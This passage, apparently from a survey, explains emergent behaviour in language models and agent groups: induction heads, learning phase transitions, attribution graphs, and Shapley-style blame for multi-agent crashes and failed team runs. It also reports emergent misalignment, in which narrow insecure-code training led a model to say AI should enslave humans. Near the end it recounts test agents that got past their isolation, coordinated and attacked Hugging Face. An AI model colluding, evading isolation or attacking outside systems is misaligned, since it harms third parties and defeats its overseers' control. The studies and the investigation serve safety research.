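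Larger models may not add this way either. A survey by Berti and colleagues cites Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models handle multi-digit sums one digit at a time and store partial results in their hidden layers. The general idea that memorising and generalising compete has held up better. Abramov and colleagues (2025), also cited in the survey, produced grokking on real-world questions that require combining several facts, after adding more facts to the training data. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that giving a network more to memorise delays generalisation.

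### Two heads that continue a pattern

The best-known attempt to explain an ability of language models in this way concerns in-context learning, the use of earlier text in a prompt to predict what comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced much of it to a pair of attention heads. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and "Mrs" has just appeared again.

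1. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token to the token after it. The start of "Dursley" therefore carries a record that "Mrs" came before it.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, looks for a position with a record that matches the current token. It finds "Dursley" and raises the probability of that name.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never appeared together in training. Implementing it normally takes two layers, because the later head uses the earlier head's output.

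Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference in loss was below 0.15 nats until the model had trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. At that level, the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

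The models' errors changed as expected from the mechanism. After the transition, models got better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter* but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone is weak evidence, since something else could have caused both changes. For example, the model might have learned to pass information between layers in general, which would help many mechanisms at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper ones acquired it sooner. The researchers also switched off individual heads in small models and found that, in those with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They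 did not run these tests on their largest models, and some of the large models had only about 15 saved copies each, so their claim about large models rests mainly on correlation.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same coincidence in a small network, where the loss suddenly fell to nearly zero as the induction circuit formed. After training, cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Earlier in training, that path had helped lower the loss.

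### How the account has changed for larger models

Later work suggests that induction heads are more a step towards in-context learning than the whole of it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares them with function-vector heads in models including GPT-2 and versions of Pythia with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The output of a function-vector head represents the task that the examples in a prompt share, such as translating into French. The two kinds of head are distinct, though heads that score highly as one kind tend to score highly as the other. Learning a task from examples depended mostly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

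The result does not contradict the measurements of Olsson and colleagues, who studied how much better models predict tokens that come later in a text, not how well they learn a task from a few examples. But it means that a mechanism can appear when an ability first improves and still have a smaller role in the finished model, as Olsson and colleagues had warned.

Some induction heads work on more abstract patterns. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue a pattern such as ABA regardless of which words fill the positions. According to Berti and colleagues, heads in early layers replace the words with variables, heads in middle layers predict the next variable, and heads in later layers convert that variable back into a word. A simple classifier could identify the variable from the network's activations with over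 98% accuracy, even for words it had not been trained on. The circuit appeared in three model families with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on three kinds of task.

Four versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked robust attention heads for the first stage and did badly on the rule task. This links the ability with the mechanism across models, though GPT-2 is also older than the others and was trained on different data.

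In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how an induction head forms in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training moves the model's parameters within a space of only 19 dimensions, and found in experiments that three of these account for the head's emergence. In this simplified setting, the time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long.

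Three variables that describe how an ability forms come close to the compact description that Krakauer and colleagues require. They also make it possible to predict when the ability will form, which Nanda and colleagues could not do for grokking. It is unclear how much of this holds in an ordinary language model, where induction heads form alongside many other mechanisms and the text is far less regular.

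*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes five stages in the training of a small language model, which earlier researchers had identified. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Heads that attend to the previous token begin to form in the third stage, and induction heads begin to form in the fourth. This order makes sense if induction heads depend on the earlier heads. The main change in the fifth stage remains unidentified.

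### Learning as a phase transition

Singular learning theory offers a general reason why learning might happen in stages. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible parameter settings and updates it with each new example. After n examples, the learner favours the region of parameters with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

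F = nL + λ log n

Here L is the average loss in that region, so nL measures how badly the region fits the data. The local learning coefficient λ measures complexity, and is low if many small changes to the parameters barely change the loss.

Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 and λ = 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.25 and λ = 60. Choosing the complex solution lowers the loss term by 0.05 per example but raises the complexity term by 50 log n. With 1,000 examples, the reduction is 50 and the increase is about 345, so the simple solution has the lower free energy. The two solutions balance at about 9,100 examples. The odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy, so the learner switches abruptly even though both terms change smoothly. The odds are about 85 to 1 against the complex solution 100 examples before the balance point, and about 85 to 1 in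 its favour 100 examples after it.

In practice, developers instead train networks with gradient descent, which follows one path through the parameters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to ordinary training is still a conjecture. The paper extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where it associates transitions with a rapid fall in regret (the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally) and a rapid rise in the estimated λ.

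*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) notes that λ is hard to estimate. The project uses small networks, which researchers can train many times, to study how far free energy can account for when a model will grok. A reliable answer would provide the warning that the progress measures for addition lack. But a rise in λ would not show which ability is about to appear, so researchers would still need to examine the mechanism or test the model.

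*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the theory to connect the stages to the training data. A training example's influence on the model should vary during training and peak at the transitions. If so, measuring influence only in the finished model could miss examples that helped an ability form, because the text that triggered a mechanism may no longer have much effect once the mechanism exists.

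### A change of character after narrow training

Researchers usually look for the mechanism of an ability they already know about. Emergent misalignment is a better test because hardly anybody expected it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

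The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code. Berti and colleagues list the effect among harmful emergent behaviours in their survey. "Emergent" here means unexpected generalisation from narrow training, which can happen without a larger model or a sudden jump.

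In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then compared the model before and after the narrow training to see which features had become more active. A few of these corresponded to types of character. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

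Adding this feature's pattern to the original model's activations made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned model's activations reduced the misbehaviour. The feature's activity also helped to predict which models would become misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

This is good evidence that an internal feature can explain a surprising behaviour, because it concerns what changed between two models that could be given the same prompts. However, steering shows only that the feature can produce and suppress the behaviour. Other features may contribute, and the explanation does not show why flawed code activates a toxic character. A plausible reason is that the original training data contains many texts in which people who do one kind of harm also do others.

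### A graph for one prompt

The toxic-persona feature accounts for a tendency across many questions. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace how internal features produce one particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*. It begins with a replacement model, which imitates the original but uses internal features that people can more easily interpret in place of its ordinary neurons. For a given prompt, the method then has three steps:

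1. Run the original model and keep its attention patterns fixed. Add whatever correction the replacement needs to reproduce the original's activations exactly on that prompt.
2. Calculate how much each active internal feature contributes directly to each later one and to the output.
3. Remove the weak connections and group related features, so that a person can read the graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one example, they prompted the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Scoring the influence of the input words "Dallas" and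 "capital" on the answer would not have revealed the intermediate step through Texas.

They found the graphs satisfactory for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful published examples capture only part of what the model does, because some of the computation goes through the correction terms, which have no interpretation, and pruning removes more of it from the graphs.

The graphs are also local in much the same sense as LIME. With attention patterns and corrections fixed, each internal feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier ones, but this sum holds only for the prompt being analysed. The model might answer a different question about Texas by another route. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out why a head attended to one token and not another, which is the main thing to explain about an induction head. In the "Mrs Dursley" example, the graph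 could show that information came from the earlier "Dursley", but not that the head attended to that token because "Mrs" came before it.

Researchers could combine graphs from many prompts to see whether the same internal features recur, then test those features on new prompts by intervening on them. This would support an account of a general ability. But explaining how the ability arose would also require graphs from earlier copies of the model and a way to recognise the same feature in each. The explanation would also leave out the system around the model, as any model-level account does.

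### Whether to begin with behaviour

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, argue that researchers should first work out what a model does. They imagine that a laboratory releases the "Newformer", a model with a completely new architecture that outperforms all existing models. It has no attention heads, nobody else can afford to train it, and smaller versions don't show the same behaviour. Most existing tools for studying transformers would be useless for studying it. This has already happened in a milder form, since methods for inspecting the gates of older recurrent networks don't apply to transformers, which have no such gates.

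A catalogue of behaviours would still be useful. It could record whether the Newformer copies names from its input, repeats phrases too often or learns from examples, and under what conditions. Holtzman and colleagues think benchmark scores can't replace it, just as performance data for a bicycle would not reveal how its gears work. For example, a good summary of an article requires copying unfamiliar names, but a summarisation score doesn't show whether the model copied them.

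They define a behaviour as a rule B that predicts some aspect of a model's output from its input, such as whether the text will get caught in a loop. Among possible rules, they prefer the one that minimises

length of B + α × H(output | B)

The first term is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule. The second is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the rule's prediction is known, weighted by α. A copy of a deterministic model would predict its outputs perfectly, but it would be as long as the model and explain nothing. The criterion resembles Krakauer and colleagues' demand for a compact description, except that it applies to outputs and doesn't require internal variables.

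The history of induction heads supports their case. Researchers first noticed that transformers copy from their input, which led others to find heads that copy, and then induction heads. Recurrent networks also copy, although they lack these heads, so the description of the behaviour applies to them even though the mechanism does not. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by asking the model open questions, and no one knew which internal change to look for until then.

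However, behaviour is a poor guide to what a network is learning during the plateaus. The parity network performed at chance for most of training, while its relevant weights grew steadily. Judged by its behaviour, the addition network seemed only to memorise until shortly before it generalised. In both cases, researchers knew which ability to expect and could look for signs of it inside the network. For an ability nobody had thought of, they would not know what to test or which mechanism to look for.

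## Dividing a collective outcome among agents and actions

Looking inside a network can explain what that network does, but a crash in a market with many agents doesn't happen inside any one of them. Some researchers therefore use the arithmetic of feature attribution to score agents, or their individual actions, instead of input features, and to explain the collective outcome instead of a model's output. This at least gives attribution the right target, because the scores add up to the size of the crash.

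### Three sellers

Suppose agents A, B and C own the same stock. The market crashes if at least two of them sell, and all three sell. To find the Shapley values, we add the sales one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the first sale has no effect, the second causes the crash and the third changes nothing. Each agent sells second in a third of the orders, so each gets a value of ⅓, and the values add up to 1.

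Leave-one-out is a simpler method that removes one agent at a time from the full group. Without A, the other two still cause the crash, so A gets 0. B and C also get 0, so the method assigns no agent a share of the crash.

Both results are correct. Leave-one-out shows that stopping any one seller would have changed nothing. The Shapley value assigns each seller ⅓ of the crash because their roles were equal, but this share does not measure the effect of stopping one seller.

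Teams of language-model agents often contain this kind of redundancy. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points, when any one would have been enough. Each agent's Shapley value is 14/3, or about 4.7 points, while leave-one-out again gives each agent 0.

### A score for every action before a crash

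Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate Shapley values for every action that came before an extreme event. They used three simulations:

- In EconAgent, 10 agents decide at each step whether to work and how much to consume.
- In TwinMarket, 10 agents buy, sell or hold ten stock indices.
- In SocialNetwork, 20 agents write posts and like, dislike or ignore the posts they see.

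They ran each simulation with five language models and collected five runs per model that ended in an extreme event. For the economy and the market, they measured risk at step t as

R(t) = 0.94 · R(t − 1) + 0.06 · e(t − 1)²

Here e is the change in inflation, or in the market's return, from one step to the next. A sudden swing therefore raises the risk, and its effect fades by 6% per step. For the social network, risk is the variance of the agents' beliefs. Experts set a threshold for each simulation, and the extreme event occurs when the risk first exceeds it.

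The scoring has four steps:

1. Treat each agent's action at each step as a separate player. An EconAgent run lasts about 34 steps on average, so it has about 340 players.
2. For any set S of actions, run the simulation again with the actions in S as recorded and a safe action in place of every other. Experts chose the safe actions, which are to work and consume 80% in the economy, to hold in the market, and to do nothing on the social network.
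3. Take the final risk of this run and subtract the final risk of a run in which every action is safe. The result is v(S).
4. Add the recorded actions one at a time in random order and credit each with the change in risk. Repeat this for 1,000 orders and average the results.

Scoring one run takes about 340,000 new simulations. These take little compute because each action is either recorded or chosen by the experts, without running a language model. Tang and colleagues checked the sampling on small cases with 4 agents and 5 steps, where they could try all of the roughly one million sets of actions. The sampled scores matched the exact ones with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions. Real runs have more than ten times as many actions, so each action's score is probably smaller relative to the sampling error.

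### Totals by time, agent and behaviour

Because the scores are additive, one can total them by step, agent or type of behaviour. The totals by step show when the risk arose. In EconAgent, the running total reached 90% of the threshold well before the event, with an average of 46% to 79% of the run remaining, depending on the model. In SocialNetwork, it reached that level only just before the event. The totals by agent can point to a cause that a designer could change. In one TwinMarket run, an agent with a high total had instructions to invest for the short term, and one with a low total had instructions to invest for the long term.

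The general conclusions that Tang and colleagues draw from these totals are less convincing. They say that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events, because the Gini coefficient of the agents' totals is often above 0.4. This coefficient is 0 if all the totals are the same size and approaches 1 if one agent has all the risk. But it would be 0.4 if six of ten agents shared the risk equally and the other four had none, and about 0.4 if the totals were drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. The average coefficients were 0.46 to 0.61 in EconAgent, which suggests some concentration, but only 0.33 to 0.40 in SocialNetwork.

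The finding that agents raise and lower risk together has a similar problem. At each step, the measure divides the size of the agents' combined score by the sum of the sizes of their separate scores. Ten random scores would give about 0.3, and the averages in TwinMarket were between 0.25 and 0.35. The values in the other two simulations were higher than chance would produce.

### Removing the highest-scoring actions

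To test the scores, Tang and colleagues replaced the three or ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how the final risk changed. In the EconAgent simulation, replacing the top three cut the risk by 36% with GPT-4o mini agents but raised it by 32% with Qwen-Plus agents.

The scores for the Qwen-Plus economy still contained some information, since replacing three random actions raised the risk by 86%. These increases probably occurred because an action can be safe when everybody takes it but disruptive when only a few do. Risk in this simulation depends on changes in inflation, and if households have consumed little for months, a few that suddenly consume 80% may cause such a change. The Shapley value averages an action's effect over many mixtures of recorded and safe actions, whereas the test replaces three actions and keeps all the others. A high average therefore doesn't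 guarantee that the replacement will lower the risk in the mixture tested.

In most of the 30 comparisons, the Shapley scores led to the largest fall in risk. AgenTracer, a rival method that trains a model to estimate contributions, did better in six. In TwinMarket with Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the three actions AgenTracer ranked highest cut the risk by 45%, compared with 17% for the three with the highest Shapley scores. For the top three actions in TwinMarket, the results for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku are identical to two decimal places for all five methods, which suggests a copying error.

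### What agents would have done instead

The test and the scoring both use reruns in which the agents repeat their recorded actions, even when the events that led to those actions have not occurred. The test therefore can't show what would happen if the agents were free to respond.

In the three-seller market, suppose that A sells on its own initiative, and that B and C sell only because they see A sell. If we replace A's sale with "hold" and replay the other two, the market still crashes. If B and C can react, they hold too and there is no crash. The scores for the two kinds of rerun are as follows:

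| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, actions replayed | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Shapley value, agents react | ⅔ | ⅙ | ⅙ |
| Leave-one-out, actions replayed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, agents react | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the agents react, a crash requires A and at least one follower. A therefore completes the crash whenever it joins second or third, which happens in two thirds of the orders.

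Replay is useful for measuring how much an action contributed directly, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, so a recording of a rival's prices would be a useful control in the pricing experiments. But an event that emerges from interaction usually depends on agents responding to one another, and replay leaves out those responses. It can also produce histories that no group of agents would generate, much as SHAP can produce inputs that pair huge loans with tiny repayments. On the social network, an agent might "like" a post that its author never wrote in the altered history.

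Live agents would make the calculation require far more computation. On average, half of the actions in each rerun are recorded ones, and an agent would have to decide each of these afresh. A language model would have to make more than 50 million decisions for a single EconAgent run. It would also be unclear what the players are, because if B would not have sold, there is no sale by B to keep or replace. Treating whole agents as the players, instead of actions, avoids this problem.

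### Running a team without one of its members

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, score whole agents and rerun the team with live agents. Their teams had four or five workers, sometimes with a coordinator, and did tasks such as office work, web research and programming. The collective outcome was usually the success rate. They argue that an agent has no single importance, because its score depends on what the analyst does to the agent, how they weight the combinations of other agents, and which outcome they measure.

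The weighting often mattered little. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value ranked the agents similarly, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on what was done to the agents. Leave-one-out also used 2 to 12 times fewer tokens. Part of the agreement came from agents the team could not do without. In the programming team, only one agent could edit the solution, so every combination without it failed and both methods ranked it as essential. On the office tasks, where two agents had the same role, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. As with the three sellers, leave-one-out gave most agents scores near zero because the full team could manage without any one of them.

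Lu and colleagues wanted to find the agent whose instructions were most worth improving, and the choice of intervention affected how well the improved teams performed. An existing method picks the agent by the effect of removing it. Improving that agent's instructions led to teams that succeeded on 44.2% of tasks, compared with 48.0% when the agent was picked by the effect of improving its instructions. They used separate tasks to score the agents and to test the improved teams, so the gain does not come from testing on the tasks used for scoring. Asking a language model to imagine the team without an agent took little computation but did not reliably match the effect of actually removing it.

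An agent's contribution depended just as much on which outcome was measured. In a simulated team of doctors, Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind one agent at a time. A new model for the specialist improved the team's score on medical ethics by 6 percentage points but slightly reduced its diagnostic accuracy. A new model for the safety reviewer lowered both. Replacing the models of three agents chosen in this way raised the ethics score by 4 points without reducing accuracy, while removing three agents lowered it by 4.6 points.

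These reruns avoid the main weakness of replay, because the remaining agents can respond to the change. They are practical for a team of five, which has 32 combinations, but each additional agent doubles that number. Leave-one-out needs only one extra run per agent, but in a crowd of similar agents it would probably give nearly every agent a score near zero.

### A formula for a million accounts

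*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* avoids reruns. Its method starts from recorded quantities for each agent, such as its number of posts, and a macro variable f calculated from them. It then applies Integrated Gradients with agents in place of input features. All the agents' quantities rise together from a baseline to their recorded values, and an agent's score is the total effect of its own quantities on f along the way. The method is a version of a rule that Aumann and Shapley devised in 1974 for games with a continuum of players. When f has a suitable formula, the integral has an exact solution, and scoring a million agents takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for sampled Shapley values on the same computer.

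The researchers applied it to 1,671,587 active accounts on the social network Bluesky over 14 days in April 2026. One of their macro variables, which they call heat, combines three averages:

f = log(1 + average reach × average activity × average resonance)

An account's reach is log(1 + n), where n is its number of followers. Activity and resonance use the same formula, but n is the number of its posts on a topic for activity and the number of replies to those posts for resonance. With a baseline of zero, the integral gives each account a share of the heat equal to the average of its shares of total reach, activity and resonance. An account with 0.1% of total reach, 0.4% of total activity and 0.1% of total resonance gets 0.2% of the heat.

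The table shows how the heat of a technology topic divides among accounts with different numbers of followers. The biased panel draws its members from the most visible 5% of accounts. The researchers consider this selection a plausible stand-in for how small studies choose their agents.

| Accounts scored | Top 1% | Next 9% | Remaining 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,671,587 | 3.7% | 19.9% | 76.4% |
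| Biased panel of 100 | 11.3% | 36.7% | 52.0% |
| Random panel of 100 | 0.8% | 9.7% | 89.5% |

The top tenth by followers therefore receives 24% of the attribution in the full data and 48% in the biased panel. The random panel underestimates this share, at less than 11%.

Ordinary accounts receive a large share of the attribution partly because reach is calculated as the logarithm of follower count. An account with a million followers therefore has only about three times the reach of an account with 100. If reach were the follower count itself, it would have 10,000 times as much, and the most popular accounts would presumably receive far more of the attribution.

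### When a small panel can stand in for the whole

The researchers also proved that multiplying all of a panel's shares by the same number can always correct them if the macro variable is linear, meaning that it is an average of one term per agent. The theorem does not guarantee this for nonlinear variables, where one agent's effect can depend on the values of others.

If three agents have values 1, 1 and 2, the baseline is zero and the macro variable is the average, their shares are ¼, ¼ and ½. A panel with only the first and third agents gives them shares of ⅓ and ⅔. Both are 4/3 times the original shares, so multiplying them by ¾ corrects them.

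Now let the macro variable be the sum of the products of all pairs of agents' values, divided by the square of the number of agents. Each agent's score is proportional to its own value times the sum of the others' values. The scores are therefore in the ratio 1 × 3, 1 × 3 and 2 × 2, and the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. In the panel of two, the scores are proportional to 1 × 2 and 2 × 1, so each agent gets ½. The first agent's share has grown by a factor of 5/3 and the third agent's by 5/4, so no single factor can correct both.

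The theorem shows only that some nonlinear variables fail in this way. On the Bluesky data, the mismatch left after the best rescaling was practically zero for the linear variable and ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 for the three nonlinear ones, where 1 means that rescaling doesn't help at all.

However, nonlinearity explains little of the gap between 24% and 48%, most of which the researchers attribute to how the panel was chosen. About 20 of the 100 accounts in the biased panel belonged to the top 1% by followers, compared with one in 100 in the full data. With a linear variable, the share of the top 1% rose even more, from about 2% to 22%. A correction factor would not fix this either, because it can rescale the shares of accounts in the panel but can't recover the shares of those left out. A study of prominent accounts is therefore a poor guide to what everybody else contributed.

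### Recorded activity and influence

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* explicitly treats a large share as a fact about the formula, not a claim about causes. This caveat matters because the heat formula has no term for who influenced whom. If one account's post prompts 1,000 others to post, the formula credits those posts to the 1,000 accounts that wrote them. The original account gets credit only for its followers, its posts and any direct replies.

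The choice of baseline can also change which agents the outcome is attributed to. Suppose half of a population holds belief 0 and the other half holds belief 1, and we measure polarisation by the variance, which is ¼. With a baseline of 0, the method attributes all of the variance to the people at 1, because those at 0 do not move along the path. With a baseline of ½, everyone gets an equal share. For the same reason that people at 0 get no share with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels no attribution when its baseline is a black image.

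The main result comes from Bluesky accounts, not simulated language-model agents, so it is not evidence about such agents. The researchers also tested the method on simulations with 10 and 20 agents, where its rankings largely agreed with sampled Shapley values. In the 10-agent economy, replacing the behaviour of the five highest-scoring agents reduced the macro variable by 76%, compared with 40% for five random agents, but leave-one-out did equally well. A simulation with 1,000 agents used a language model only to create personalities and sample messages, and fixed rules then governed most of what happened. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested the method on a million agents with a macro variable that a language model determines.

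### How far the limits of attribution remain

Additive scores for agents don't show how the agents' actions combine, as with AND and OR. Each seller's Shapley value would still be ⅓ whether one sale were enough to crash the market or the crash required all three. However, preventing the crash would mean stopping all three sellers in the first case and any one of them in the second. Scores for pairs and triples of agents would distinguish these cases, but the number of scores grows as fast with the number of agents as it does with the number of input features.

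Whether agents can react makes a larger difference. Two of the crowds in Granovetter's square had identical local scores, although raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 would have stopped the riot in only one of them. We can now score each person's contribution to the 100 rioters, where removing someone means keeping that person from rioting:

| Crowd and person | Any method, actions replayed | Shapley value, others react | Leave-one-out, others react |
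|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0 to 99: threshold 0 | 1 | 5.19 | 100 |
| Thresholds 0 to 99: threshold 1 | 1 | 4.19 | 99 |
| Thresholds 0 to 99: threshold 99 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| One 0, the rest 1: threshold 0 | 1 | 50.5 | 100 |
| One 0, the rest 1: threshold 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Replaying actions gives everybody a score of 1, because each person adds one rioter. The million-agent formula, applied to the share of people rioting, would also divide the riot equally. Once people can react, the scores differ between the two crowds. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the person with threshold k joins only if all k people with lower thresholds have joined. The Shapley value therefore splits the credit for that rioter equally among k + 1 people, and the person with threshold 0 gets 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/100, or 5.19. In the other crowd, the person with threshold 0 gets full credit for one rioter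 and half the credit for each of the other 99, or 50.5.

Attribution can therefore overcome one of its limits at the group level if someone reruns the group with agents that respond, which neither the replayed simulations nor the Bluesky formula does. Even live reruns can't find a cause that all the agents share. In the naming game, groups of 24 copies of Llama 3.1 tended to settle on M because every copy had the same hidden bias towards it. Averaged over many runs, the copies are interchangeable, so the Shapley value has to give each of them 1/24 of the group's preference for M. It would give the same shares if the preference came from the prompt. Telling these causes apart would require changing the model or the prompt for all the agents at once.

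## Explaining groups by traces, simulation and macro-level models

Dividing responsibility for a crash fairly among the agents doesn't tell us how the crash developed, what would have prevented it or whether a larger group would crash too. To answer these questions, researchers read the record of what the agents did, rerun the group with something altered, or describe the whole group with a few variables and calculate how those variables will change.

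### Finding the step where a team failed

A trace is the log of a run, with every message, action and tool result in order. Developers often find faults in a team of agents by reading its traces, which is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do this instead. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed attempts to answer real-world questions. The logs come from 127 teams, 126 of which were assembled by an algorithm. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that accounts for about 58 of the logs.

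The judge has to find the decisive error, which is a mistake that would have turned failure into success if the agent had not made it. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with the mistake at t corrected) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. In the flight example, this would be the note that said "Thursday" at step 4.

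Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error using a corrected run, in which everything before step t stays the same but they also adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". If that includes repairing unrelated mistakes, the definition would count even a harmless early error as decisive. Nobody carried out these corrected runs. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and judging what would have happened, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

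Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o as the judge:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge sees the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

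The table averages the results with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Procedure | Right agent, generated teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| All at once | 53% | 54% | 13% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| Binary search | 37% | 44% | 20% | 7% |

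In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues credit "the best method" with average accuracies of 53.5% in naming the agent and 14.2% in finding the step, but the first comes from judging the whole log at once and the second from going step by step. The 14.2% is not much better than the 11.6% expected from guessing. For Magentic-One, 8% accuracy is four or five correct logs, compared with two or three by chance.

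Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because an agent usually acts many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a judge can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. Log length also matters, and all three procedures found almost none of the decisive errors in logs of 93 to 130 steps. Allowing an error of five steps either way raised the all-at-once result for Magentic-One to 43%, but the shortest logs have only 5 to 17 steps, so this 11-step window covers most or all of each one.

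Combining two procedures helped. When the judge first named an agent from the whole log and then went through only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12% of the Magentic-One logs. Stronger reasoning models gave mixed results. OpenAI's o1 reached 14% when it went step by step, but DeepSeek R1 did worse than GPT-4o in three of four comparisons.

The totals over many logs were more useful than the verdicts on individual logs. All three procedures agreed with the experts about which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures. This could help a developer decide what to improve first, though that agent might rank first simply because it acts most often.

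Later methods do better than these older judges. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to turn each step into a list of numbers. A smaller model then scores how far each step departs from the pattern of the others. This method beats the language-model judges on Who&When and uses less computation. AgenTracer, the rival method in Tang and colleagues' study of extreme events, is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled errors, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026).

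The best step-level results come from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), which models how an error spreads from one step to the next. Its method was the most accurate at finding the step at fault on both parts of Who&When, and it held up relatively well on long logs. However, every method in the comparison was markedly worse at finding the step than at naming the agent responsible.

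*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a newer benchmark, also requires identifying one responsible agent and one decisive step, but some failures have no such step. In the market with three sellers, undoing any one sale while the others go ahead doesn't prevent the crash, so by the formula above the crash has no decisive error.

### The agents that acted together in July 2026

A much larger case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to find out what the agents had done and why. *Brief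 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had only six days on OpenAI's premises, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. To reconstruct events, they traced messages to the agents that had written and read them.

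The traces show a division of labour. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted these assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that started with the coordinator. The agents also adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting one another, though they sometimes still conflicted.

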